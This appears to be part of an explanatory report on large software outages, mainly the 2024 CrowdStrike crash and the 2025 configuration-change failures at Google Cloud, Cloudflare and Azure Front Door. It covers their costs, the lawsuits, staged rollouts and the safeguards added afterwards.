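CrowdStrike now releases content in stages to successive groups, which it calls *rings*. Meyers told the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2024 that updates go first to the company's own machines, then to customers who choose early access, and then become generally available. Customers can delay an update further or refuse it. According to CrowdStrike, engineers monitor each ring during a waiting period and roll the update back if they find crashes, surges in false alarms or performance problems.

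Meyers suggested early access for test computers and a longer delay for the most critical systems. He said CrowdStrike cannot override a customer's choice to wait, however serious the threat. He did not expect the company to release updates less often.

The pause after the outage suggests that customers can tolerate some delay in receiving new detection rules. CrowdStrike stopped sending Channel Files and planned to resume on 7 August, 19 days after the crash. The sensor's other detection methods kept working, but the company evidently judged that going without new rules was safer than risking another faulty one. A staged release would delay new rules by only a few hours.

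CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes the changes in more detail. A new distribution system moves content from ring to ring automatically, based on measurements of the machines' health. Customers can set different schedules for test computers, workstations and critical servers, and track each release's progress on a dashboard. They can also pin a machine to one version of the content until they choose to change it. In September 2025, CrowdStrike appointed Amjad Hussain as its first Chief Resilience Officer, reporting to the chief executive (CrowdStrike, 2025).

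CrowdStrike has also changed the sensor to detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode without human help, so a crashed machine is less likely to need an in-person visit. Of the changes since the outage, this one deals most directly with the slow repairs of July 2024. It works only if the sensor runs long enough after each restart to recognise the problem.

CrowdStrike now releases content in stages, but *One Year Later* does not give the size of the rings, the length of the bake times or the thresholds that stop a release. Without those figures, customers cannot estimate how many machines a faulty file would reach before the company stopped it.

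## What did the CrowdStrike outage cost, and what changed afterwards?

The outage grounded thousands of flights and coincided with disruptions at hundreds of hospitals, but nobody has added up its full cost. The most widely quoted figure, $5.4 billion, comes from a model and covers only large American companies.

### Observed disruption

When the outage began, researchers at the University of California, San Diego were already scanning hospital networks over the internet to detect ransomware attacks. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used those scans to find services that stopped responding on 19 July 2024. Every three hours, the researchers' software probed internet addresses belonging to hospitals that use Epic, an electronic health-record system. Another scan, every two and a half hours, tested the interfaces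 through which other programs request patient records. The researchers counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of its addresses that responded moved at least two standard deviations from the level of the previous two weeks, or if its record interface stopped responding.

By this measure, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had disruptions. The record interfaces failed 128 times that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. The researchers classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring systems and portals for viewing scans. They judged another 631 irrelevant to care or could not identify them.

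The scans show that a service stopped responding, but not why, or whether a patient was harmed. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected hospitals used its software, and pointed out that Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage around the same time. Ordinary faults are unlikely to explain the jump from six failures to 128, but the scans can't separate CrowdStrike's effect from Azure's. They may also have missed some disruption, because many hospital computers, such as those on the wards, have no public internet address.

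Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days after the outage and delayed more than 10,000, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) gives about 1,500 cancellations for United Airlines, while United says it cancelled more than 1,600, or about 12% of its schedule.

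### Estimated losses

Five days after the outage, the insurance company Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft (*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion*, 2024). The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that direct loss here means lost revenue and added expenses. The affected companies' accounts for the period did not exist yet, so Parametrix based the estimate on its records of earlier cloud failures and its monitoring of 6,000 technology businesses.

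The model assigns the loss to 125 companies, at an average of about $44 million each. Health companies and banks bear 57% of it, although they earn 20% of Fortune 500 revenue. The six airlines lose about $860 million in total, while the 130 manufacturers lose $36 million.

Delta later put its lost revenue and added costs at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to Claims Journal's *Delta Must Face Passenger Lawsuit Over Massive CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). United reported a covered loss of $113.7 million to its insurers. Together these come to about $614 million, which leaves $246 million of Parametrix's industry total for the other four airlines, so that total is plausible. However, both airlines were seeking payment when they gave these figures, so they had a reason to estimate high.

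The $5.4 billion figure leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and companies based outside the United States, so the worldwide loss was probably much higher. It also leaves out individuals' losses. One Delta passenger said that he and his wife missed a $10,000 cruise and that the airline offered $219.45.

### How much insurance covered

Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the losses it estimated, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated insured losses at $300 million to $1 billion, and the risk analysts CyberCube at $400 million to $1.5 billion. The insured share is low partly because large companies accept a high *retention*, the amount they must pay themselves before a policy pays. United's retention was $50 million, or 44% of its covered loss.

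United is also in dispute with one of its insurers, Homesite, which covers half of a $10 million layer of coverage that begins once other policies have paid $45 million. On 20 July 2026 Homesite asked a federal court in Chicago to rule that it owes nothing, according to Romero's *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (2026). United sued Homesite the next day. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven other insurers had paid.

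United and Homesite disagree about $20.4 million that United spent on meals, hotels, travel credits and similar costs for stranded passengers. United says the law required these payments. Homesite says United has not identified any such law, and notes that the airline called its travel certificates "gestures of goodwill". The dispute could decide whether United's loss reaches Homesite's layer, which starts at $45 million above the retention. The loss above the retention is $63.7 million with the passenger payments and $43.2 million without them. Homesite also alleges that United had already recovered some of its losses from third parties.

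### Why Delta took longer to recover

Recovery times varied widely even within one industry. Of the 553 hospitals whose disruptions appeared in the address scans, 58% recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than 48 hours. Parametrix concluded that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud services, where administrators could repair servers remotely.

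Delta and United had both installed CrowdStrike's software, but United was fully back online by the morning of 22 July and cancelled one flight that day, according to Homesite's complaint. The Hill's *Judge rules Delta must face lawsuit over massive computer outage* reports that Delta cancelled more than 4,500 flights from 19 to 21 July. Up to 2,500 of Delta's 7,000 cancellations therefore came after United had recovered.

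The failure of Delta's system for matching crews to planes, which the Miami Herald describes, was probably a more important cause of its delays than the need to repair each device by hand. Australian Aviation's *Delta Air Lines to face class action over CrowdStrike outage* (2025) attributes the delays to those repairs, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because other airlines' computers had crashed in the same way. Delta said at the time that its crew-tracking software could not process the number of changes the shutdown had caused. An airline that has repaired all its computers still cannot fly if it does not know which pilots are available and where they are. Each cancellation can also leave a crew in the wrong city, which adds to the backlog.

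Delta blamed its reliance on CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's "antiquated IT infrastructure". In August 2024 Microsoft's lawyer wrote that Delta had apparently failed to modernise and that its crew-tracking system ran on technology from companies other than Microsoft. Delta replied that it had invested billions of dollars in IT since 2016. Passengers suing the airline allege that it turned down help from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, according to Slashdot's *Delta Air Lines Class Action Cleared For Takeoff Over CrowdStrike Chaos*.

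These accounts are partly compatible. CrowdStrike's file caused the crashes, and Delta's dependence on one system that was slow to recover probably prolonged the disruption. United's recovery shows that a large airline could restart within about three days, but it doesn't show that Delta's equipment was older.

### Lawsuits and the transport department's inquiry

CrowdStrike describes the main cases against it in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, and in its report for the quarter to April 2026. The table gives the latest reported status of these cases and two related matters.

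| Matter | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Delta against CrowdStrike | Judge dismissed part in May 2025; the parties were still exchanging evidence in spring 2026 |
| Air passengers against CrowdStrike | Passengers lost in June 2025 and on appeal in May 2026, then asked for a rehearing |
| Shareholders against CrowdStrike | Judge dismissed the case in January 2026; the judgment is final |
| Shareholders against CrowdStrike's directors and officers, on the company's behalf | Courts dismissed the cases in March and April 2026 |
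| Air passengers against Delta | Some claims still pending in June 2026 |
| US transport department's inquiry into Delta | Closed without penalties; made public in June 2026 |

Delta's lawsuit bears most directly on testing. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the airline try to prove that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She dismissed the claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. She cited Delta's allegation that testing the update "on one computer" would have revealed the error. A judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Delta still has to prove the allegation, though the technical record supports it.

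The passengers' case against CrowdStrike failed because of the Airline Deregulation Act, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). This 1978 federal law overrides state laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in a one-word opinion. The passengers then asked the full court to review that decision (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). The Act concerns airlines and would not stop a hospital patient from suing, so Computer Weekly went too far in concluding that the original ruling effectively protects CrowdStrike from consumer suits over its customers' disruptions.

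Passengers have had more success suing Delta. *Delta must face passenger lawsuit over massive computer outage* (Reuters, 2025) reported that a federal judge allowed some claims over refunds and others under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the judge let passengers pursue some claims he had earlier dismissed.

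The transport department investigated how Delta treated its passengers, not why its systems failed. It decided in November 2025 to close the inquiry, but the decision became public only on 15 June 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike outage*). The department said that Delta had provided prompt refunds and adequate help. But it also cited a presidential instruction that enforcement should serve the public interest, and it had recently reversed penalties against other airlines, so the closure is weak evidence that Delta treated its passengers well.

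### Liability caps and the incentive to test

Software contracts often limit how much a vendor must pay if its product fails. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the contract to cap Delta's remaining claims in the "single-digit-millions of dollars", according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of the $500 million Delta says it lost. Courts often refuse to apply such caps to gross negligence, which is probably why Delta's gross negligence claim matters so much to both companies.

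A cap weakens the vendor's financial reason to test. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a similar outage by one percentage point. If the outage would cost customers $5.4 billion, the precaution saves them an average of $54 million a year. From July 2024 to April 2026, CrowdStrike recorded about $196 million in expenses related to the incident, after insurance. If another outage cost the vendor the same amount, the precaution would save it an average of only about $2 million a year. A precaution costing $10 million a year would therefore benefit customers as a group but lose the vendor money.

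This example understates the vendor's incentive because it leaves out lost sales and damage to reputation. CrowdStrike began changing its testing and release process within days, long before any court ruled on its liability. But a vendor that has never had a visible failure faces less of this pressure.

Under unlimited liability, the vendor would have to charge enough to cover the losses of airlines and other highly exposed customers, who would then have less reason to maintain their own backups. A contract could instead cap the vendor's liability only if it takes a specified precaution, such as releasing each update to a canary group first.

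### Changes to Windows and official guidance

Microsoft can demand more of security vendors than most customers can, because the vendors' products depend on access to Windows. In 2025 it tightened the terms of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for antivirus vendors. Members must release updates gradually through deployment rings, monitor them for harm and test their incident response procedures. These are conditions of membership rather than legal requirements. Microsoft's June 2025 announcement did not specify a minimum ring size or a minimum wait between rings.

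Microsoft also announced a new Windows platform that lets security products run outside the kernel, with a private preview for selected vendors planned for July 2025. It did not ban existing kernel drivers, so if a vendor keeps its product in the kernel, a content update can still crash Windows by triggering a defect in the driver.

Microsoft also developed *quick machine recovery* for computers that cannot start. It announced the feature in November 2024 and released it for Windows 11 the following year. After repeated failed starts, the computer loads a separate recovery system, connects to the network and looks for a fix from Microsoft. This could have spared technicians many of their visits in July 2024. The feature works only if the computer has a working network connection and Microsoft has already prepared a fix. At release, it was on by default in the Home edition of Windows, but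 business administrators had to enable it.

In October 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Safe Software Deployment* with the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre. The guide advises software manufacturers to test each release, use it internally, try it on a canary group and then roll it out more widely in controlled stages. It is voluntary, but a customer with enough bargaining power could require the same steps in a purchase contract.

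## Why do configuration changes escape the checks applied to code?

Large internet companies generally built staged rollouts for code before settings. They designed the systems that distribute settings to be fast and accurate, so a harmful setting reaches every server as reliably as a good one. Google and Cloudflare had major outages this way in 2025, although both already released code in stages.

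The engineering blog post *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (Surfing Complexity, 2021) attributes the gap partly to tools. Netflix's deployment tool, Spinnaker, could release code one region at a time well before it could release settings that way. Salesforce had automated staging for many of its systems, but its staff still staged changes to DNS (the service that translates website names into network addresses) by hand when one such change led to an outage. Settings are also hard to test away from live systems because, as a reader of the post pointed out, a test system differs from the real one mainly in its settings.

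### How a setting reaches every server

Cloudflare distributes settings with Quicksilver, a *key-value store* (a database that looks up each value by its name). A value might be the address where Cloudflare should send a website's traffic. Plouviez explains in *Introducing Quicksilver* that Cloudflare's servers need such values for virtually every request and cannot fetch them over the internet each time. Each data centre must also keep working if it loses contact with the central systems. Cloudflare therefore keeps the settings close to the servers that use them.

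When somebody changes a setting, one data centre records the change and gives it the next number in a single worldwide sequence. Servers in each data centre then request the latest changes from a higher tier and pass them on. A server that receives change 25 right after change 23 can detect that it missed change 24. According to Cloudflare's *Quicksilver v2* (2025), the system held more than five billion entries and served 330 cities by July 2025. By then, most servers stored only the entries they were likely to need and looked up the rest elsewhere.

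The numbering ensures that every server applies every change in the right order, but it doesn't protect against a value that will crash the program that reads it. Plouviez describes a safeguard against one kind of configuration error. Each database has an identifier, which stops a server from loading page rules into the DNS database, for example. But a harmful page rule would still reach the right database on every server.

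According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), the company releases new code in stages, first to its own employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free accounts. Each stage must pass health checks before the rollout continues, and the system automatically rolls back a version that fails. Until the outages of late 2025, Cloudflare did not release configuration changes this way.

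### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

The defect behind this outage was already in every region when a policy with blank fields triggered it. Service Control, which authorises requests and checks quotas, runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a database there.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, the bad policy spread to all those databases, and the new quota-checking code crashed when it tried to use a missing value. Each time Service Control restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

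Google had built a "red button" into the new code, a kill switch that turned off the part that served the policy. The incident report that Ventrata reproduced shows that the switch was not ready for immediate use. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready about 25 minutes after the incident began, and finished rolling it out within 40 minutes.

Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read. Programs usually avoid such a surge with *randomised exponential backoff*, which makes them wait a random time after each failed attempt and widens the range of possible waits with every failure, but Service Control lacked it. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at once and send some traffic to databases elsewhere, and the region took up to 2 hours 40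 minutes to recover. Parametrix's *GCP Outage June 2025* (2025) found that nearly all requests to core services there failed for 2 hours 35 minutes. About 16% of the more than 7,000 online service providers that the insurer monitors had some disruption.

Most other regions also took longer to recover than the 40 minutes suggests. According to a preliminary Google statement in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), the outage began at 10:49 a.m. and every region except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48 p.m. Both accounts can be true if products needed time to recover after the switch took effect.

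The fault also looked different from one service to another, which makes a common cause harder to recognise. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, recorded repeated "unauthorised" errors from Spotify, while requests to Fitbit timed out or returned "service unavailable". Google's status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for its first notice.

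According to Google's report, a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. With a flag, Google could have turned on the new quota check for its internal projects first and then region by region. But turning it on for those projects would have exposed the fault only if they also had a policy with blank fields, because ordinary policies did not cause the faulty lines to run. If Google had still been turning on the check on 12 June, the flag would more certainly have limited the damage, because regions where the check was off would have ignored the bad policy.

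Google also promised to copy such data to its regions gradually, leaving time to detect problems, even where the business needs near-instant consistency. It said it would change Service Control to *fail open*, so that requests still go through when a check breaks.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management product scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program, and customers can use the scores to block bots. A machine-learning model calculates the score from about 60 traits of the request, called *features*. Attackers change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new version of the file listing these features every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

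Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, described how this file brought down the network:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change to permissions on the database that supplied the list of features. Users could now see details of underlying tables that the database had previously hidden from them.
2. The query that built the file asked for the columns of a table by name but did not specify which database to search. It had always found one table. Now it also found the underlying copy, so its results contained duplicates.
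3. The duplicates pushed the file past 200 features, the most that the bot software accepted. The limit existed because the software reserved memory in advance to run faster.
4. The newer version of Cloudflare's *proxy*, the program that handles customers' traffic, had no code to deal with this error and crashed. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Prince says only that the number of rows in the faulty file more than doubled. The published figures imply that it more than tripled, because doubling a list of 60 features gives 120, which is still below the limit.

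Customers on the older proxy saw no error pages, but the proxy gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors.

At first, the network failed intermittently. The database ran on a cluster of machines, and engineers were gradually updating their permissions. Every five minutes, the query ran on some part of the cluster, producing a bad file if that part had the new permissions and a good one if it didn't. Each file quickly replaced the last one around the world, so the whole network could fail, recover and fail again. Eventually every machine had the new permissions, every file was bad, and the failure became constant.

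Cloudflare had staged the change, but only across its database machines. It did not stage the rollout of the file those machines produced, so updating part of one cluster was enough to break the proxy in every city.

The responders at first wrongly suspected an attack that was flooding Cloudflare with traffic, because internal errors rarely come and go like this. The company had recently faced several very large attacks of this kind. Its status page, which ran entirely on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both.

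An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and staff began investigating a minute later. They were not confident that the bot file was responsible until 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped the system from making new files. By 14:30 they had sent out an earlier, working version, and most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but by Prince's timeline, around three hours passed between the first errors and 14:30.

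Many customers could not log in to change their own settings during this time, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. Prince promised that the company would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users, and that it would add more global kill switches.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, a kill switch caused Cloudflare's next outage. Engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React Server Components, a common tool for building websites. To inspect larger requests, they began raising the amount of each request the proxy holds in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released this change gradually.

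During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing security rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off using the global configuration system, which does not roll out changes in stages.

Cloudflare (2025) explains why such a minor change did so much damage. The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which told the proxy to run a second set of rules. Engineers followed the standard procedure and disabled the first rule with a kill switch, which they had used in several earlier incidents but never on an "execute" rule. The proxy correctly skipped the second set of rules, but a later line of code failed when it tried to read their missing results, a defect that had been in the code for years.

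The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. A customer's site failed only if it ran on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of managed security rules. The change had reached the whole network by 08:48 UTC, one minute after release, and automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and fast distribution restored all traffic a minute later, but most of the outage had already passed. Cloudflare later said its own security controls had delayed staff in reaching the tools they needed.

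Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) comments that engineers always judge imperfectly which changes are risky. The second change looked safer than the first. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a caching setting that engineers were "pretty sure" would do no harm, but that took YouTube down for 13 minutes. If engineers use a staged rollout only for the changes that worry them, they will miss cases like these.

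Cloudflare pointed out that its newer proxy, written in the programming language Rust, did not have the December error, and that languages like Rust prevent this type of mistake. In November, however, the Rust proxy crashed while the older one kept serving pages. A stricter language removes some latent defects, but the programmer still has to decide what happens when a file exceeds a limit.

### How often settings cause outages

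In a sample of thousands of Google's internal outage reports from 2010 to 2017, new program versions triggered 37% of the outages, configuration changes 31% and hardware 2%, according to Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*. At Facebook, configuration changes caused 16% of service-level incidents, according to the company's own published work, cited in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). *Reading postmortems*, an essay on public outage reports, calls configuration bugs the most common cause of really bad outages, though this is one engineer's impression.

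None of these figures shows that a configuration change is riskier than a code change. Facebook's engineers changed settings more often than code, so the risk per change could well be lower. Surfing Complexity considers this explanation but rejects it without giving any numbers. The Google figures do support protecting settings about as well as code, because the two kinds of change triggered almost equal shares of Google's outages.

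Checking configuration values is not enough to prevent failures. Sun and colleagues also report, from their experience with hundreds of incidents, that simple mistakes such as typing errors rarely cause failures, because reviewers and automatic checks catch them. More often, a valid new value makes the program run code that contains a hidden bug. In one case, an administrator of the data-processing system Hadoop turned on an authorisation check. The setting was valid, but it exposed a bug that appeared only when somebody later tried to refresh a queue.

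The researchers' solution was to run programmers' existing code tests with the settings about to go live. They converted tests from five systems into 7,974 tests of this kind, which detected 62 of 64 real past failures. The result is encouraging, but all 64 failures were already known, and the method works only if somebody has written a test for the relevant part of the program.

Simple tests might have prevented all three outages of 2025. Google could have loaded the blank policy into a test copy of Service Control, and Cloudflare could have loaded the oversized file into a test copy of its proxy. Catching the December fault would have required a test that applied the kill switch to an "execute" rule and then sent a request through the proxy.

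### Facebook's earlier system

Facebook had already built many of the checks that Cloudflare lacked. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes Configerator, a system that checks each new setting in four ways. Automatic validators test the values, then another engineer reviews the change as if it were code. Changes that affect the website also go through tests in an isolated environment. Finally, a canary release tries the setting on live servers, for example on 20 machines and then on a cluster of thousands, and checks measurements such as how often users click on links.

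Facebook kept its fast distribution system and placed a short trial, the canary stage, in front of it. The trial took about ten minutes, and a setting then reached hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds.

A ten-minute canary test is too short to reveal some faults. A 2016 review of *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* asked whether the canary would catch a slow memory leak, or harm to a service other than the one under test. In *Configurations* (2026), a podcast from Facebook's parent company, Meta, two of the company's engineers explain that some programs read a setting only when they start, so a canary server can look healthy because it has not yet loaded the change. For some of these services, Meta now deliberately restarts the programs during a longer rollout that averages a couple of hours.

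False alarms also make checks on configuration changes less effective. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an article by a Meta engineer, gives a hypothetical example in which a safe change passes three slightly unreliable checks 86% of the time. Adding three more checks, one of them very unreliable, lowers the chance to 23%, but leaving out the very unreliable one raises it to 76%. If safe changes often fail, engineers learn to ignore the results. One Meta engineer repeatedly retried a change that crashed every program it reached, apparently assuming that the failures were noise. Meta prevented a major outage because another system had compared the attempts and warned that the crashes were real.

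### Snapstone

On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had completed the work that would have prevented both of its 2025 outages. The main addition is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually while monitoring the network's health, and rolls it back automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare's teams could already release configuration changes this way, but each had to do considerable work of its own, so they did it inconsistently.

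A team can use Snapstone for any kind of setting, including a data file like the one that failed in November or a control flag like the one in December. Cloudflare says a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible because the proxy failed as soon as it loaded the file, so even a short bake time would have revealed the problem. The December fault was just as immediate, but a canary group would have shown it only if it included customers on the older proxy who used the managed rules. Faults that appear after the rollout has finished are harder to catch, as Microsoft found with its Azure Front Door service in October 2025.

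If Cloudflare still makes a new bot file every five minutes, any rollout that takes longer than that will overlap with the next one. The company must either refresh the file less often or run several versions at once. Its announcement does not say which it chose. It also says that internal changes go out gradually "in most cases" but does not list the exceptions.

Cloudflare also changed how it writes code. Its internal rules now ban the Rust command behind the November crash, except in tests and build scripts, and AI reviewers check all new code against the rules. These checks reduce the number of hidden bugs that a setting can trigger, and Snapstone limits how many servers any remaining bug can harm. The same programme also covered fallback behaviour, separating customers into groups, and emergency access for staff.

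### What slower settings would cost

The strongest case for fast configuration changes is that they help engineers fix failures. Tang and colleagues report that Facebook's engineers use them in emergencies to move traffic out of a failing region or to turn off features that consume too much computing power. The @Scale article notes that Meta could prevent every outage caused by a configuration change by banning such changes, but engineers would lose one of their main tools for ending other outages.

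Meta's podcast describes a faulty change to Instagram that had reached four regions and was causing errors that users could see. Engineers could reverse it very quickly because it was a setting. If it had been a new version of the program, they would have had to re-release the old version to all four regions. Meta's engineers are considering putting all new code behind settings so that they can turn it off faster.

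Cloudflare's bot file, like antivirus signatures, has to be updated quickly to respond to attacks. If every new file spent ten minutes on a canary group first, most of the network would be using information ten minutes older. That delay would probably do little harm compared with the November outage, which lasted about three hours.

The December outage is weaker evidence than it seems that configuration changes skip checks because they must go out quickly. Cloudflare was responding to an urgent threat, but it released the urgent change gradually. It instantly released an unimportant change that turned off a testing tool, although nobody needed that tool off everywhere within a minute. The speed of each release depended on which release tool engineers happened to use.

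An operator can keep much of the benefit by treating withdrawals differently from new settings. Reversing a recent change usually returns servers to a state they have already run in, so there is less reason to wait. A kill switch is less predictable because it can put a program into a state it has never been in. Operators can test each switch on a few servers before they need it, using every type of rule or feature it is meant to disable.

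## How can a staged rollout pass every check and still fail everywhere?

A staged rollout catches a fault only if the fault harms the first machines while staff or automatic checks are still watching them. It can fail to do so in four ways:

- The harm appears after the bake time has ended.
- The canary group never meets the trigger.
- Somebody takes the change around the health gate, or the release system does so by mistake.
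- The harm depends on a load that only the whole system experiences.

In Google's June 2025 outage, the condition that triggered the failure was absent during the rollout. Microsoft, which has written in detail about its own failures, had outages of all four kinds in 2025 and 2026.

A stage catches a fault only if B > L + d, where B is the bake time at that stage, L is the delay between a change arriving on a machine and the first harm, and d is the time needed to detect that harm. An operator can therefore catch more faults by waiting longer at each stage or by changing the software so that faults show sooner.

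### How Azure Front Door handles a customer's change

Microsoft's Azure Front Door receives traffic for customers' websites at more than 200 locations around the world and passes it to the customers' servers. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe three release speeds in *Azure Front Door*. New software takes two to three weeks to reach every location. Shared security data, such as attack signatures, goes out daily with a bake time of more than 12 hours. A customer's settings, such as a new routing rule, used to reach every location in 5 to 10 minutes, which is normal in the industry. Both October 2025 outages began with customers' settings.

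The service's *control plane* accepts a customer's change and translates it into metadata for the *data plane*, the servers that handle traffic. A protection system called ConfigShield releases the metadata to a small group of sites and then to wider ones. At each stage, errors and delays must stay within strict limits, and ConfigShield rechecks the sites it updated earlier. When a rollout finishes, the system saves the result as the *last known good* version, the target for any automatic rollback.

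On each server, a master process accepts new settings and manages the worker processes that serve customers. Before the outages, the server handled an update in this order:

1. The master process loaded the new settings and applied them.
2. It applied them to the workers, which used them for new requests and finished current requests with the old ones.
3. The server sent positive feedback to the release system, which could then continue the rollout.
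4. The master process later freed the memory that held the old settings. This cleanup was *asynchronous*, meaning that the server did not wait for it before reporting success.

The 9 October outage began in step 1, and the 29 October outage began in step 4. Both times, the metadata triggered a latent defect in the servers' software.

### 9 October 2025: a cleanup outside the gate

On 7 October, a customer's change triggered a control plane defect that produced incompatible metadata. ConfigShield stopped the metadata from spreading. Two days later, engineers tried to clear the stuck metadata by hand, and their cleanup bypassed ConfigShield. The metadata moved past the canary sites and crashed servers at some of the sites in the next stage.

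According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)*, the cleanup began at 07:30 UTC and the first harm to customers came at 07:50. Monitoring detected the problem at 08:13, but the harm grew until 09:15. It was mainly in Europe, where availability fell by about 6%, and Africa, where it fell by about 16%. Availability had fully recovered by 12:50, although some customers had slow connections for longer.

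At 09:04, engineers traced the crashes to a "previously identified" bug. Microsoft therefore seems to have known about the defect before the cleanup, perhaps because ConfigShield had blocked the same metadata two days earlier. That block left stuck data for staff to remove. They may not have thought of removing it as releasing a change, just as Cloudflare's engineers saw little risk in turning off an internal testing tool.

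A release system can also skip its own stages. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes Microsoft's report on an earlier outage. The company normally sent such changes through five rings over several days, starting with one that held no customer data. A latent defect kept the release system from interpreting its deployment instructions, so it sent the change to every ring at once, even though nobody had overridden the stages.

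### 29 October 2025: a crash after every check had passed

Twenty days after the first outage, a different series of customer changes, processed by two versions of the control plane, again produced incompatible metadata. This time the servers loaded it, applied it and reported success. The metadata passed every health gate and spread worldwide, and the system saved the bad version as last known good.

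Then the cleanup step ran. To free old settings safely, the master process counts how many parts of the program still refer to them. A bug in this counting crashed the master process, which took down everything else that handled traffic on the server. According to outside measurements in ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis*, the affected servers refused connections outright, whereas overloaded servers usually respond more and more slowly.

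The bad metadata had reached every site before it caused any harm, so even an instant response could not have protected part of the fleet. The outage affected customers from 15:45 UTC, and Microsoft's alerts prompted an investigation at 16:04, according to Mintlify (2025). Azure's management website also depended on Front Door, so engineers had to move it elsewhere for administrators to use it. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* reports that engineers blocked further changes at 17:30, began sending out the last known good configuration at 17:40 and confirmed recovery at 00:05 the next day.

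An ordinary rollback would not have helped, because the saved snapshot was the version that caused the crashes. According to *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, engineers had to modify the snapshot by hand. The source is mohitmishra786's personal blog, but its account fits Microsoft's statement that the rollout had updated the snapshot. Each crashed master process then had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours, most of the time between 17:40 and midnight.

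Microsoft at first explained the failure differently, saying in an early report quoted by InfoQ that a software defect had let deployments bypass its safety checks. Tiwari and colleagues wrote in December that the checks had run and passed. The first explanation would require Microsoft to make the checks compulsory, while the second would require checks that cover more of what the servers do. The December account is more detailed, and it is probably more reliable because Microsoft's main repair follows from it.

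### Microsoft's repairs

Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. It made all configuration processing *synchronous*, so a server now finishes processing a change before it reports success. Microsoft says any fault caused by incompatible metadata now appears within 10 seconds at every stage. In the condition above, this cut L to a few seconds.

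Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the bake times, so that a customer's change took about 45 minutes to reach every site. This alone might not have prevented the October outage. A longer bake time helps only if the servers crash before it ends, and Tiwari and colleagues do not say how soon the servers crashed after loading the metadata. The longer rollout also delayed customers' urgent changes, and Microsoft treated it as temporary.

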